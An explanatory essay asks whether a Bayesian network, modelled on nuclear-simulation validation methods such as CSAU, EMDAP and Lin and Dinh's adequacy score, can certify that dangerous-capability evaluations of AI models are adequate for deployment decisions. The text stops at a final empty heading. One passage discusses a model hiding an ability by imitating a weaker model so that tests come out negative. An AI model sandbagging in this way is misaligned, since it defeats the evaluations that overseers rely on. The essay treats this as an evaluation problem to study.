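# Can a Bayesian network certify that an AI capability evaluation is adequate for a deployment decision?

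## What it means for an AI evaluation to be adequate

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone build a biological weapon. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and the results inform the deployment decision, which covers whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Several large developers set a capability level in advance, called a threshold, at which they will add protections or hold a model back. Someone then has to judge whether the tests were good enough to determine which side of the threshold the model is on.

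Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with computer simulations of reactor accidents. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (Lin and Dinh, 2020) proposes a way to turn the evidence for and against such a simulation into a probability that it is adequate, meaning accurate enough for its intended use. "Adequate" needs a different definition for an AI evaluation, as a recent release shows.

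### A decision from September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same underlying model. Fable is the general release version and has extra safeguards, some of which Mythos relaxes for vetted users. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if the model could replace the world-leading specialist that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

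Anthropic gathered several kinds of evidence. Experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. In a tabletop exercise, biologists paired with experts in using language models planned a defence against an engineered crop pathogen, and graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'. Two automated tests measured how well the model could design RNA sequences and predict whether altered virus shells would assemble. The model passed a benchmark of notable capability on both, and Anthropic judged that it matched the top performers among 57 people at the leading edge of the field on the RNA task.

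So a fair part of the evidence suggested that Mythos 5.1 had the capability. Anthropic still concluded that the model falls below CB-2, because the people who worked with it found that it offered few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, occasionally misreported the literature and wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated constraints. The company released the model with the expanded biology safeguards it had already chosen for the previous Mythos. Three weeks later, it made much the same decision about Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

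### Three claims that are easy to run together

A decision like this one involves three separate claims:

- The model lacks the capability.
- The evaluation would have found the capability if the deployed system had it.
- Deploying the system is acceptably safe.

An AI evaluation is adequate if it is likely enough to reveal a capability that the deployed system has. A developer who relies on an inadequate evaluation may still be right that the model is harmless, but only by luck.

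Anthropic called its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient, and wrote that they may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive. It added that getting the most scientific help out of a model is error-prone even for experienced researchers. The expert testers mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, rather than the finished model. Anthropic suspects that the snapshot's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's, and those weaknesses are the reason the model stayed below the threshold. Anthropic says similar weaknesses show up readily in the finished model too, and it lowered its confidence only modestly. It gave no figure for the chance that its tests would have missed a model that does cross CB-2.

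The safety of deployment depends on much besides capability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats capability as potential and notes that actual harm also depends on the deployment environment, the user's intent and any filtering of outputs. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but released the model anyway with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then tested the model on Zero Energy, a realistic company network with no deliberately planted way to break in. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. But AISI had switched the cyber safeguards off, and its *Cyber Testing of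 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. The test was sensitive enough, since the model broke in, but the case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards.

Adequacy therefore matters mainly when a developer relies on a negative result. A developer that doubts its tests can instead act as if the capability were present. Anthropic does this for a lower threshold, CB-1, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes, and applies the protections regardless. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it paused some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, according to iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). A worked example in *Understanding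 as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) goes further and relies on controls that work the same way however capable the AI agent is. All of these options cause delays or restrict legitimate users, so developers will still want to rely on negative results where they can.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a test may miss a capability, but also that other priorities may override an accurate finding. Better tests address only the first problem, so even a perfect test may not affect the deployment decision.

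### What a negative result is worth

Suppose that before any testing a company puts the probability that its model has some dangerous capability at 30%. Suppose also that the test raises no false alarms, so every model without the capability gets a negative result. The company runs the test and the result is negative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability most simply in terms of odds:

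odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds that the model is capable are the probability that it is capable divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 30% becomes odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the negative result if the model is capable divided by the probability of that result if it is not.

If the test detects 90% of capable models, it misses 10% of them, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1/1 = 0.1. The odds fall to about 0.043, which is a probability of 4.1%. If the test detects only half of capable models, the ratio is 0.5, the odds fall to about 0.21, and the probability is 17.6%.

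Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are capable and 700 are not. The better test misses 30 of the 300, so 30 of the 730 models with a negative result are capable. The worse test misses 150, so 150 of the 850 models with a negative result are capable. The company sees a negative result in both cases, but the remaining risk is more than four times as high with the worse test. False alarms matter far less here. If the better test also wrongly flagged one in ten of the models that are not capable, the risk remaining after a negative result would be 4.5% instead of 4.1%.

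The detection rate an evaluation needs depends on the decision. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance of having missed the capability. If it initially puts the probability that the model has the capability at 30%, it needs a test that detects about 98% of capable models. If it starts at 5%, it needs a test that detects only about 81%. The same test can therefore be adequate for one model and inadequate for another. Lin and Dinh similarly call for stricter requirements on simulations as the consequences of an error grow.

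All of these percentages are invented, and the detection rate is the hardest to replace with a measured one. Measuring it directly would require running the test on many models known to have the capability and counting the misses. Such models don't seem to exist for CB-2. Anthropic reports that none of its expert testers has yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading expert.

The problem is worse if a model hides an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give a lower bound on a model's capability, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may come from a model that lacks it or from one imitating such a model. If the imitation is good enough, the two behave identically, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the negative result leaves the 30% unchanged. On this account, pushing the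 model harder does not help, but changing the evaluator can.

### The same example as a Bayesian network

A company that is unsure how good its test is can include that uncertainty in the calculation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a probability table, and one can use the network to compute the probability of any node given the others.

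The example needs three nodes. The model is capable or not capable. The test is strong (it detects 90% of capable models) or weak (it detects 50%). The result is positive or negative. The result depends on both the model and the test, so an arrow runs from each of them to the result, and they are called its "parents".

The diagram has no arrow between the model and the test. Leaving it out means assuming that, before the result comes in, learning how capable the model is would not help the company judge how good the test is. That assumption is wrong if more capable models are also better at hiding what they can do, because the same test is then weaker against them. In that case, the diagram needs another arrow.

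A node without parents has a single probability. Here, the model has a 30% chance of being capable, and the test has, say, a 50% chance of being strong. A node with parents has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. The third column below shows that table's probabilities for a negative result. In each row, the probability of a positive result is 1 minus the value in that column.

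| Model | Test | Probability of a negative result | Joint probability with a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | Strong | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.015 |
| Capable | Weak | 0.50 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.075 |
| Not capable | Strong | 1.00 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.350 |
| Not capable | Weak | 1.00 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.350 |

The last column follows the rule that defines these networks. The joint probability, meaning the probability that all the nodes take particular states together, is the product of each node's probability given its parents:

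P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

After a negative result, the company keeps only the four rows that match it. Their probabilities add up to 0.79, the overall probability of a negative result. The two of them with a capable model add up to 0.09, so the probability that the model is capable, given the negative result, is 0.09/0.79, or 11.4%.

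A negative result is also slight evidence that the test is weak. It lowers the company's probability that the test is strong from 50% to 46% (0.365/0.79), because weak tests produce negative results more often than strong ones do. People can easily overlook this effect when weighing evidence informally, but the network calculates it automatically.

With three nodes, the diagram needs six numbers, only one fewer than a full list of joint probabilities. With ten two-state nodes and at most two parents each, it needs at most 40 numbers instead of 1,023. Someone still has to supply those numbers and decide where the arrows go, and the arithmetic will produce a result even if the numbers are wrong.

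*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers' thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs and proposes Bayesian networks that combine test results, data on attacks and expert opinion to estimate the risk of harm. That estimate bears on whether deployment is acceptably safe. Evaluation results are one of the inputs to these networks, whereas a network for adequacy has to estimate how far those results should be trusted.

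### What it would take to certify adequacy

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can find the step that fails.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has roughly this form. Its section on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) makes eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, which is a worry about adequacy. When a safety case relies on a negative test result, one of the smaller claims supporting its main claim is that the test was adequate.

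Certifying that an evaluation is adequate takes more than an argument, because someone must be accountable for the claim and an outsider must be able to check it against a stated standard. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 meets some of these requirements, since the company put its name to the conclusion and published the definition of CB-2. However, CB-2 is a standard for the model rather than the evaluation. It specifies what a dangerous model could do, but not how likely the tests must be to expose one.

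Outside checking was limited too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed a different capability of Mythos 5.1, its ability to automate AI research. It had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, plus one source that it could not disclose. In a footnote to the findings that Anthropic printed, METR wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". A probability from a Bayesian network would not fix these limits on its own, because an outsider would also need to see the tables used to calculate it and know what probability counts as a pass.

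Methods from nuclear safety may help because nuclear engineers also cannot check their predictions against the real event. They cannot flood a working power station to see whether a simulation predicted the damage. Lin and Dinh explain that data from full-scale reactor conditions are so difficult and expensive to get that engineers mostly have data from small facilities and from tests of one phenomenon at a time. The engineers then have to argue that these results apply to a full-scale reactor. AI developers have much the same problem, since they cannot stage a biological attack to find out how much a model would help.

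The field also has official procedures for this, CSAU and EMDAP, but neither produces an adequacy score. Lin and Dinh added the score. They objected that experts' judgements stay largely implicit in the official procedures, so they built a Bayesian network to make those judgements explicit. The network is a research proposal, and they demonstrated it on a simulation of flooding.

The comparison may not hold, for two reasons. The nuclear network assesses whether a simulation is accurate, while an AI developer needs to know whether a test would detect a capability the model has. Also, the physics of water does not change between the experiment and the accident, but AI systems change often. About ten weeks after the September decision, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the models in that decision. These differences leave open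 whether a network designed for simulations of a fixed physical system can certify a handful of tests on a changing AI system.

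## How nuclear regulators judge whether a simulation is adequate

A company that wants to run a nuclear power station in the United States has to show that the reactor would cope with certain accidents, such as a break in a large cooling-water pipe. It does this with a computer simulation, which it checks against smaller experiments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then decides whether the simulation is good enough to rely on.

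### The 1988 change to the cooling rule

A pressurised water reactor, the most common type, keeps its cooling water under high pressure so that it stays liquid when very hot. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water escapes or turns to steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so an emergency system has to inject more water before the fuel overheats. Engineers call this a large-break loss-of-coolant accident. They worry most about the cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which weakens the tubes and releases hydrogen.

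The NRC's rule on emergency cooling took effect in January 1974. It limits the peak cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C), and also limits how much the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen may form. At first, companies had to follow a prescribed method of calculation with many deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more decay heat than the standard figure. Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988), in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, describe an early study in which analysts removed five of these assumptions one after another. The predicted peak temperature in the later part of the accident fell by about 700°F (390°C).

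A calculation like that can show that a reactor is within the limit but gives little idea of the real margin. The pessimism also cost money, because companies had to design and operate their plants around the predicted temperatures. With more realistic estimates, they could hope to run reactors at higher power or go longer between refuellings.

In August 1988 the NRC approved a revised rule that kept the limits and let companies continue using the old method. It also let them drop the pessimistic assumptions and make a realistic, or "best-estimate", calculation, provided that they quantified its uncertainty and included that uncertainty when comparing the result with the limits.

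### One accident, followed through CSAU

Companies now needed a way to quantify the uncertainty, and the NRC needed a way to check their work. Researchers working for the NRC developed a method called Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU), where "code" means a simulation program. Boyack and colleagues presented an overview in October 1988, and the NRC published the full report, *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, in 1989.

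CSAU has 14 steps in three groups, or "elements":

1. Decide what the simulation has to represent, and check whether the code can represent it.
2. Compare the code with experiments to find out how large its errors are and whether they change with the size of the equipment.
3. Combine those errors with uncertainty about the reactor's own condition, and calculate the effect on the safety limits.

The group tried the method on a large-break accident in a four-loop Westinghouse reactor, using a code called TRAC. They first chose peak cladding temperature as the measure of safety. They left out the limits on oxidation and hydrogen, reasoning that neither would matter as long as the cladding stayed too cool to start reacting with steam. Other measures are possible, and one petition asked the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits and instead cap the share of fuel rods that rupture, at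 1% for small breaks and 10% for large ones.

Next the group chose which physical processes to study, because it was impractical to quantify the uncertainty in all of them. Experts listed the processes at work in each part of the reactor and ranked them by their influence on the peak temperature. Engineers call the result a phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT. The six highest-ranked processes for this accident included the flow of water out of the break, the heat stored in the fuel, and "bypass", in which steam sweeps the emergency water out through the break before it can reach the core.

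The ranking determines where the testing effort goes. If the experts wrongly rank a process low, nobody is likely to examine it closely later, and the final uncertainty estimate will be too small without anyone noticing. The same problem can arise when an AI developer ranks the ways a model might help an attacker and then writes tests only for the highest-ranked ones.

The group also froze the code, using one version throughout so that later changes would not undermine conclusions they had already reached. When they compared this version with the ranking, they found some gaps. For example, TRAC could not represent gas dissolved in the water, although gas was one of the six high-ranking items.

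#### Two kinds of experiment

A separate-effect test isolates one process. For instance, an engineer might build only the gap between the reactor vessel's wall and the core, and measure how much emergency water gets down it against a flow of steam. An integral test reproduces the interactions between many processes, usually in a scaled-down reactor system. Engineers need both kinds of test because a code can get each process right and still get their interaction wrong. A code can also match the overall result of an integral test while containing errors that the test doesn't locate.

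Boyack and colleagues measured the code's errors mainly with separate-effect tests, some of them at full scale. They also had many integral tests from small facilities, but they cautioned that an error measured there does not carry over directly to a full-size plant, and they treated these tests as supporting evidence. If the uncertainty they calculated for the plant had been very different from the errors in the small facilities, they would have had reason to suspect a mistake.

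#### Why size matters

Suppose engineers build a one-tenth scale model of a reactor vessel. The model has a thousandth of the vessel's volume but a hundredth of its wall area, so each litre of water touches ten times as much hot wall and tends to boil off faster than in the real vessel. Engineers can compensate for some effects like this by changing the pressure, flow rates or shape, but they can rarely correct all of them at once.

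Engineers usually use a scaling analysis to relate an experiment to the plant. They identify the ratios that govern the important processes, such as the ratio of the force of rising steam to the weight of falling water. They then design the experiment so that the most important ratios match those in the plant, and estimate the error from the ratios that do not match.

The bypass tests show how misleading small-scale tests can be. The group had data from models at 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 scale, and from one full-scale facility. TRAC overpredicted how much emergency water would get through at the smaller scales and underpredicted it at full scale. An engineer with only the small-scale data would have concluded that the code was too optimistic, when it was too pessimistic for a real reactor.

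#### Adding up the uncertainties

The first temperature peak comes while the reactor is losing pressure. The group identified seven uncertain quantities that significantly affected this peak, such as how well the fuel conducts heat. They gave each quantity a range and treated every value in it as equally likely, because the published data did not indicate a particular distribution.

In all, the group used 184 temperatures calculated with TRAC, each with one to four of the quantities changed. They fitted "response surfaces" to these temperatures, which are simple formulas that approximate the code's results and take almost no time to compute. They then drew about 50,000 random combinations of values and used the formulas to calculate the temperature for each. For the first peak, 95% of the results were at or below 1,447°F.

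That figure left out several known problems, including the missing model of dissolved gas. The group estimated how much each could change it and added that amount as a separate correction, or "bias". In the accident, the temperature peaks twice more as water floods back into the core, and the biases affected the three peaks quite differently.

| Temperature peak | 95% value before biases | Combined biases | 95% value after biases |
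|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of pressure | 1,447°F | +110°F | 1,557°F |
| First reflooding peak | 1,399°F | +84°F | 1,483°F |
| Second reflooding peak | 1,336°F | +236°F | 1,572°F |

The last peak was initially the coolest at this level, but corrections made it the hottest. The largest correction, 160°F, came from a heat-transfer formula that the programmers had not implemented cautiously enough. The final value of 1,572°F (856°C) is 628°F below the limit, so the group concluded that the plant had a significant margin.

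The group included nobody from the nuclear industry, according to Carlson's slides, but companies did adopt its method. Framatome ANP submitted its *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2003) to the NRC to support licensing, and Carlson (2003), in *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology*, explains element by element how such a method complies with CSAU.

### The 59-run rule

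Engineers often aim for a standard called 95/95. They want a temperature that the cladding would stay below in 95% of cases during an accident, given all the uncertainties. Because they can run the code only a limited number of times, they also want to be 95% confident that the temperature they report is high enough.

There is a simple way to meet this standard without response surfaces. The engineers draw a random value for every uncertain input, run the code, and repeat. Let T₉₅ be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows T₉₅, but each run has a 0.95 chance of coming out below it. The chance that n independent runs all come out below it is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them reaches it is:

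1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 58 runs this is 0.949, just short of 0.95. With 59 runs it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 1 − 0.0485 = 0.9515. The engineers can therefore run the code 59 times and report the highest temperature, which will be at or above T₉₅ in at least 95% of such sets of 59 runs.

The number 59 does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of their distributions. This is a big advantage over response surfaces, which need more runs as the number of inputs grows. The drawback is that the highest of 59 results tends to overshoot the 95th percentile. On average it falls at the 98.3rd (59/60), so the company gives up some real margin. It can recover some of this by doing more runs. With 93 runs, for instance, it can use the second-highest result and still meet the standard.

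The same arithmetic works for AI tests. If a model fails all 59 independent attempts at a task, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would succeed less than 5% of the time under the same conditions. The result does not cover a better prompt, a different task or a new version of the model.

The nuclear calculation has a similar limit because all 59 runs use the same code and input ranges. If the code leaves out an important process, every run has the same error, and adding more runs would not reveal it.

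### EMDAP and its closing question

In December 2005 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.203, which describes the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process (EMDAP). CSAU starts with an existing code, while EMDAP also covers building one. The guide applies to many kinds of accident. An "evaluation model" is the code or codes plus everything else engineers need to apply them to a particular accident, including assumptions, input values and procedures for handling results.

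NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list last updated in February 2026, still shows the guide in its original version. The agency reviewed it in 2015 and noted some issues to consider later. Such guides are not compulsory, and the NRC accepts other methods if a company can justify them. Change may be coming, since the NRC (2026) has proposed more flexible licensing rules for almost every stage of a plant's life.

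Gosdin (2025), in *The Digital Implementation of the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process*, lists EMDAP's 20 steps, which fall into four elements:

1. **Requirements (steps 1–4).** The developers specify the plant, the type of accident and the quantities that will measure safety. They list what the model must represent and rank the physical processes.
2. **Test evidence (steps 5–9).** They carry out a scaling analysis, collect existing data or run new separate-effect and integral tests, and work out how far differences in scale and errors of measurement affect the results.
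3. **The model (steps 10–12).** They plan and build it. Part of this work is choosing "closure" formulas, which fill in what the basic laws of physics leave open, such as how fast heat passes from hot metal into water.
4. **Adequacy (steps 13–20).** They check each closure formula separately for its origin, its accuracy and whether it holds at full scale. Then they check the whole model in much the same way, and finally determine its biases and uncertainties.

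After step 20, the flowchart has a single question: "Has adequacy standard been met?" If the answer is no, the developers go back to whichever element needs correcting. Otherwise, they analyse the plant.

The flowchart has no formula for deciding whether the simulation is adequate. By that point the developers have a ranking, a set of tests, a scaling analysis and an estimate of uncertainty, and someone has to decide whether these are enough together. CSAU's final result is a temperature, not a probability that the simulation is adequate.

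### What the reviewer decides

The NRC wrote Regulatory Guide 1.203 for the people who develop these models. The agency's own reviewers have a companion document, according to the guide's official notice, *Regulatory Guide* (2006). That document is *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), reissued in March 2007.

Some of its criteria leave little room for argument. The company must test the same frozen version of the model that it submits, because small changes can have unexpected effects on the results. It must use both separate-effect and integral tests. The combined uncertainty must be smaller than the design margin for the quantity in question.

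Other criteria depend on the reviewer's judgment: the model has to predict the important processes "reasonably well", and the experiments have to be "sufficiently diverse" to cover what could happen in the plant. The NRC acknowledges that it is difficult, if not impossible, to build an experiment that resembles a power station in every respect, so the reviewer has to decide whether the resemblance is close enough. It also acknowledges that the early stages of ranking can be subjective, and recommends repeating the process as new experiments and analyses come in.

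Even when a model matches the experiments well, reviewers must be satisfied that it is "getting the right answer for the right reasons" before they accept it. Two errors can cancel out in an experiment but not in a real accident. The review plan gives an example from the CSAU report, in which the predicted cladding temperatures during reflooding were good even though the predicted amount of steam in the core was wrong. Reviewers therefore compare the model with all the important measurements, as well as the one that matters for safety. A dangerous-capability evaluation can go wrong in a similar way if an AI model fails a hacking test only because a tool in the test environment was broken.

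Reviewers can run their own calculations to check the company's uncertainty estimates, or to find out whether the company ranked an important process too low. They also check that independent experts reviewed the model at key stages of its development.

The review ends with a written report that accepts or rejects the model for its intended use. The report must state what the reviewers examined, what they did not examine and why. Acceptance can come with restrictions, but the NRC notes that these are legally enforceable only if the company writes them into the model's documentation.

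When a company changes an accepted model, how much the reviewers re-examine depends on how novel the change is, how complex the simulated accident is, how conservative the model is overall and how much the plant has changed. A small correction to one formula may require repeating only some of the original tests, plus a few others to confirm that nothing else has changed, but a new way of modelling the flow of steam and water would need an extensive review.

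Lin and Dinh accept that the evidence in this process is objective but point out that people still have to rank the processes, choose how to measure the match between simulation and experiment, and decide whether the data apply to the plant. The figure of 1,572°F depends on all these choices, and the 95% attached to it does not account for the chance that one of them was wrong. Another group of experts could choose differently and report a different temperature with the same 95%.

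### Sandia's maturity model

In 2007 William Oberkampf and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, proposed a more explicit way to record such judgements. Their Predictive Capability Maturity Model is a table with a row for each of six attributes:

- how faithfully the simulation represents the shape of the real system
- how faithfully it represents the physics
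- whether the program is free of coding errors
- whether the numerical solution is accurate
- how well the predictions match experiments
- how thoroughly the developers have analysed the uncertainty

Each row describes four levels of maturity, from 0 to 3, and an assessor picks the description that fits best. A simulation might get a 3 for the quality of its program but only a 1 for its match with experiments, so its developers would know where to work next. The level a simulation needs depends on what is at stake.

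The model produces six grades but has no rule for turning them into a probability that the simulation is adequate. Deriving that probability would require further assumptions about how much a grade of 1 in one row matters when the other rows are all at 3, and how likely a simulation with those grades is to be wrong.

Lin and Dinh also object that the levels are verbal descriptions, which different assessors may interpret differently. They add that the table has no explicit place for scaling, data quality or whether the data apply to the real system. An assessor who had seen TRAC's bypass predictions tested only at 1/15 scale would have to decide for themselves how far to lower TRAC's grade for the missing full-scale test.

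## How a Bayesian network turns validation evidence into a score

Lin and Dinh provide a rule for turning grades into a probability, which Sandia's maturity model lacks. Engineers first gather evidence as usual, by following CSAU or EMDAP. They then grade the evidence, enter the grades into a Bayesian network and calculate the probability that the simulation is adequate.

### What the score describes

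Lin and Dinh define adequacy as the degree to which a simulation can represent the quantities that matter in its intended application. They write it as a set of three things:

simulation adequacy = {scenario, belief, predictive capability}

The scenario is the accident that the engineers want to simulate. A simulation can be adequate for one accident and not for another. If a building can withstand many times the force of a flood, a rough simulation is enough. But if the predicted force is close to what the walls can bear, a modest error could change the safety decision, so the engineers need a more accurate simulation and more confidence in it.

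Predictive capability is how closely the simulation's predictions match reality. Engineers usually measure it as an error, but they can also sort it into levels, as Sandia's model does. Lin and Dinh use two levels in their flooding example, acceptable and unacceptable.

Belief is the engineers' confidence in that level, expressed as a probability. It describes what people know and is not a frequency, so a score of 80% does not mean that the simulation gets 80% of floods right.

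Lin and Dinh offer a four-value scale to help experts choose these probabilities. For whether test data apply to the real plant, the scale assigns a belief of 1 to high-quality data from a full-scale system, 0.1 to data from a smaller facility that reproduces a highly relevant process, 0.01 to poor data on a barely relevant process, and 0.001 to irrelevant data. Lin and Dinh describe these values as arbitrary too, and suggest a stricter scale for accidents with severe consequences.

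### From an argument to a network

Lin and Dinh treat validation as an argument, much like a safety case. The main claim is that the simulation is adequate for the scenario, and two smaller claims support it:

- **Validation result:** the simulation's predictions match the experimental measurements closely enough.
- **Data applicability:** those measurements bear on the real plant.

Engineers need the claim about applicability because the measurements do not come from the real plant during a real accident. The claim depends on three grades, one each for relevance, scaling and measurement uncertainty.

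Safety engineers have a standard way of diagramming arguments like this one, but the diagrams don't provide a score. To calculate one, Lin and Dinh turn each claim into a node of a Bayesian network. Arrows run from the three grades to data applicability, and from both data applicability and the validation result to adequacy.

In the earlier example of an AI test, the arrow ran from the model's capability to the test result, so the company had to reason backwards with Bayes' rule. Here the arrows run from the evidence to the conclusion, so the calculation follows them forwards, and the score is a weighted average of numbers in the probability tables.

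### Grading four pipe experiments

The relevance grade depends on whether the experiment involves the same physical process as the application. Experts mostly decide this themselves, with help from a PIRT.

Engineers describe the conditions in an experiment with dimensionless numbers, which are ratios from a scaling analysis. The scaling is sufficient if the experiment's range of these numbers includes the values expected in the plant.

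The uncertainty grade depends on how precise the measurements are. All three grades are pass or fail in the simplest version of the method, though Lin and Dinh say assessors could add intermediate grades.

They illustrate the grades with a simple task, which is to predict the average speed of a fluid in a straight channel. They assume that a single dimensionless number, the Reynolds number, fully describes the flow. It compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity, so it is low for smooth, syrupy flow and high for turbulent flow. The target flow has a Reynolds number of 5,000, and the measurement error has to be less than 50% of the speed. The engineers have data from four experiments:

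| Experiment | Pipe | Reynolds numbers covered | Measurement error | Relevance | Scaling | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curved | 100–10,000 | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | Straight | 10–1,000 | 10% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | Straight | 100–10,000 | 10% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Straight | 100–10,000 | 200% | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only experiment 3 passes every grade. Experiment 1 covers the right Reynolds numbers, but it uses a curved pipe, where fluid behaves differently, so its data are irrelevant. It also fails on scaling, because Lin and Dinh allow a pass for scaling only if the data are relevant. Experiment 2 stops at a Reynolds number of 1,000, well short of the target. In experiment 4, the error is twice the speed.

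Assessors could disagree about the grades even in this simple example. Lin and Dinh write elsewhere that a flow with a Reynolds number of around 100 is irrelevant to one with a Reynolds number of around 5,000, because different physics dominates. An assessor who applied that view could fail experiment 2 on relevance as well as scaling, which would reduce its score.

### The probability tables

Data applicability depends on the three grades as follows:

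| Relevant? | Scaling sufficient? | Uncertainty acceptable? | Probability that the data are applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.05 |

Adequacy then depends on data applicability and the validation result:

| Data applicable? | Validation result acceptable? | Probability that the simulation is adequate |
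|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 |

Lin and Dinh give reasons for the order of these numbers but say they assigned the exact values arbitrarily. Earlier research on scaling led them to expect that both insufficient scaling and poor data should reduce confidence, and they assume that insufficient scaling reduces it more. They give no value for the case in which the data are inapplicable and the predictions are also wrong, so anyone using the network for a simulation that failed its tests would have to supply one.

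When the validation result is acceptable, the calculation is short. Let *a* be the probability that the data are applicable. The simulation is certainly adequate if they are, and has a 25% chance of being adequate if they are not, so:

P(adequate) = a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0.25

Suppose a simulation matches the measurements from all four pipe experiments. On its own, experiment 3 would give the simulation a score of 100%. Experiment 4, whose measurements are imprecise, would give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%, and experiment 2 would give 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. The curved pipe would give 25%, even though its data are irrelevant, because the table has no lower value for a simulation whose predictions match.

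### A flood at a power station

Lin and Dinh try the network on a simulation of a flood that damages a building at a nuclear plant, enters a room and disables a diesel generator needed for backup power. The simulation software, Neutrino, represents water as many moving particles, a technique called smoothed particle hydrodynamics. The engineers want to know whether Neutrino can predict the force of the water on fixed structures.

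Two experiments test the simulation's predictions. In the dam-break test, a gate releases a body of water, which strikes a solid object. In the moving-solid test, an object falls or floats in water. The error is the difference between the predicted and measured values, divided by the measured value, and an error below 20% is acceptable.

| | Dam break | Moving solid |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 3.6% | 5.52% falling, 4.41% floating |
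| Validation result | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Relevance | Pass | Pass |
| Scaling | Pass | Fail |
| Data quality | High | High |
| Verdict without the network | Adequate | Inadequate |

An earlier conference paper, *Assessment of smoothed particle hydrodynamics methods for simulating the external-flooding scenario* (2019), used the dam break as a benchmark and found that the software predicted the force on fixed structures reasonably well. Neutrino also predicted the moving-solid test accurately, but that experiment was too small to represent the flood. Lin and Dinh regard these two findings as apparently contradictory and use the network to combine them.

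The dam break passes every grade. Its data are applicable with probability 1, and the simulation scores 100%.

The moving-solid test fails only on scaling, so its data are applicable with probability 0.2. The printed tables then give a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. Lin and Dinh get 40% for a test with the same grades when they introduce the network, but they report 36% in the flooding case. Replacing the 0.25 in the table with 0.2 would give 36%. *Development and Application of a Data-Driven Methodology for Validation* (Dinh, 2021), a final report to the US Department of Energy, reprints the study with both the 0.25 and the 36% unchanged.

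The last step combines the two scores. Lin and Dinh give the dam break a weight of 0.73 and the moving solid a weight of 0.27:

0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 36% = 83%

With 40% for the moving solid, the result would be 84%, so this mismatch hardly matters.

The grade for the quality of the dam-break data matters much more. Lin and Dinh rated it as high, even though they took the measurements from graphs in published papers and had no information about their uncertainty. If the dam break had failed on uncertainty, its score would have been 70%, and the combined score calculated from the printed tables would have been 62%.

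### How much each test counts

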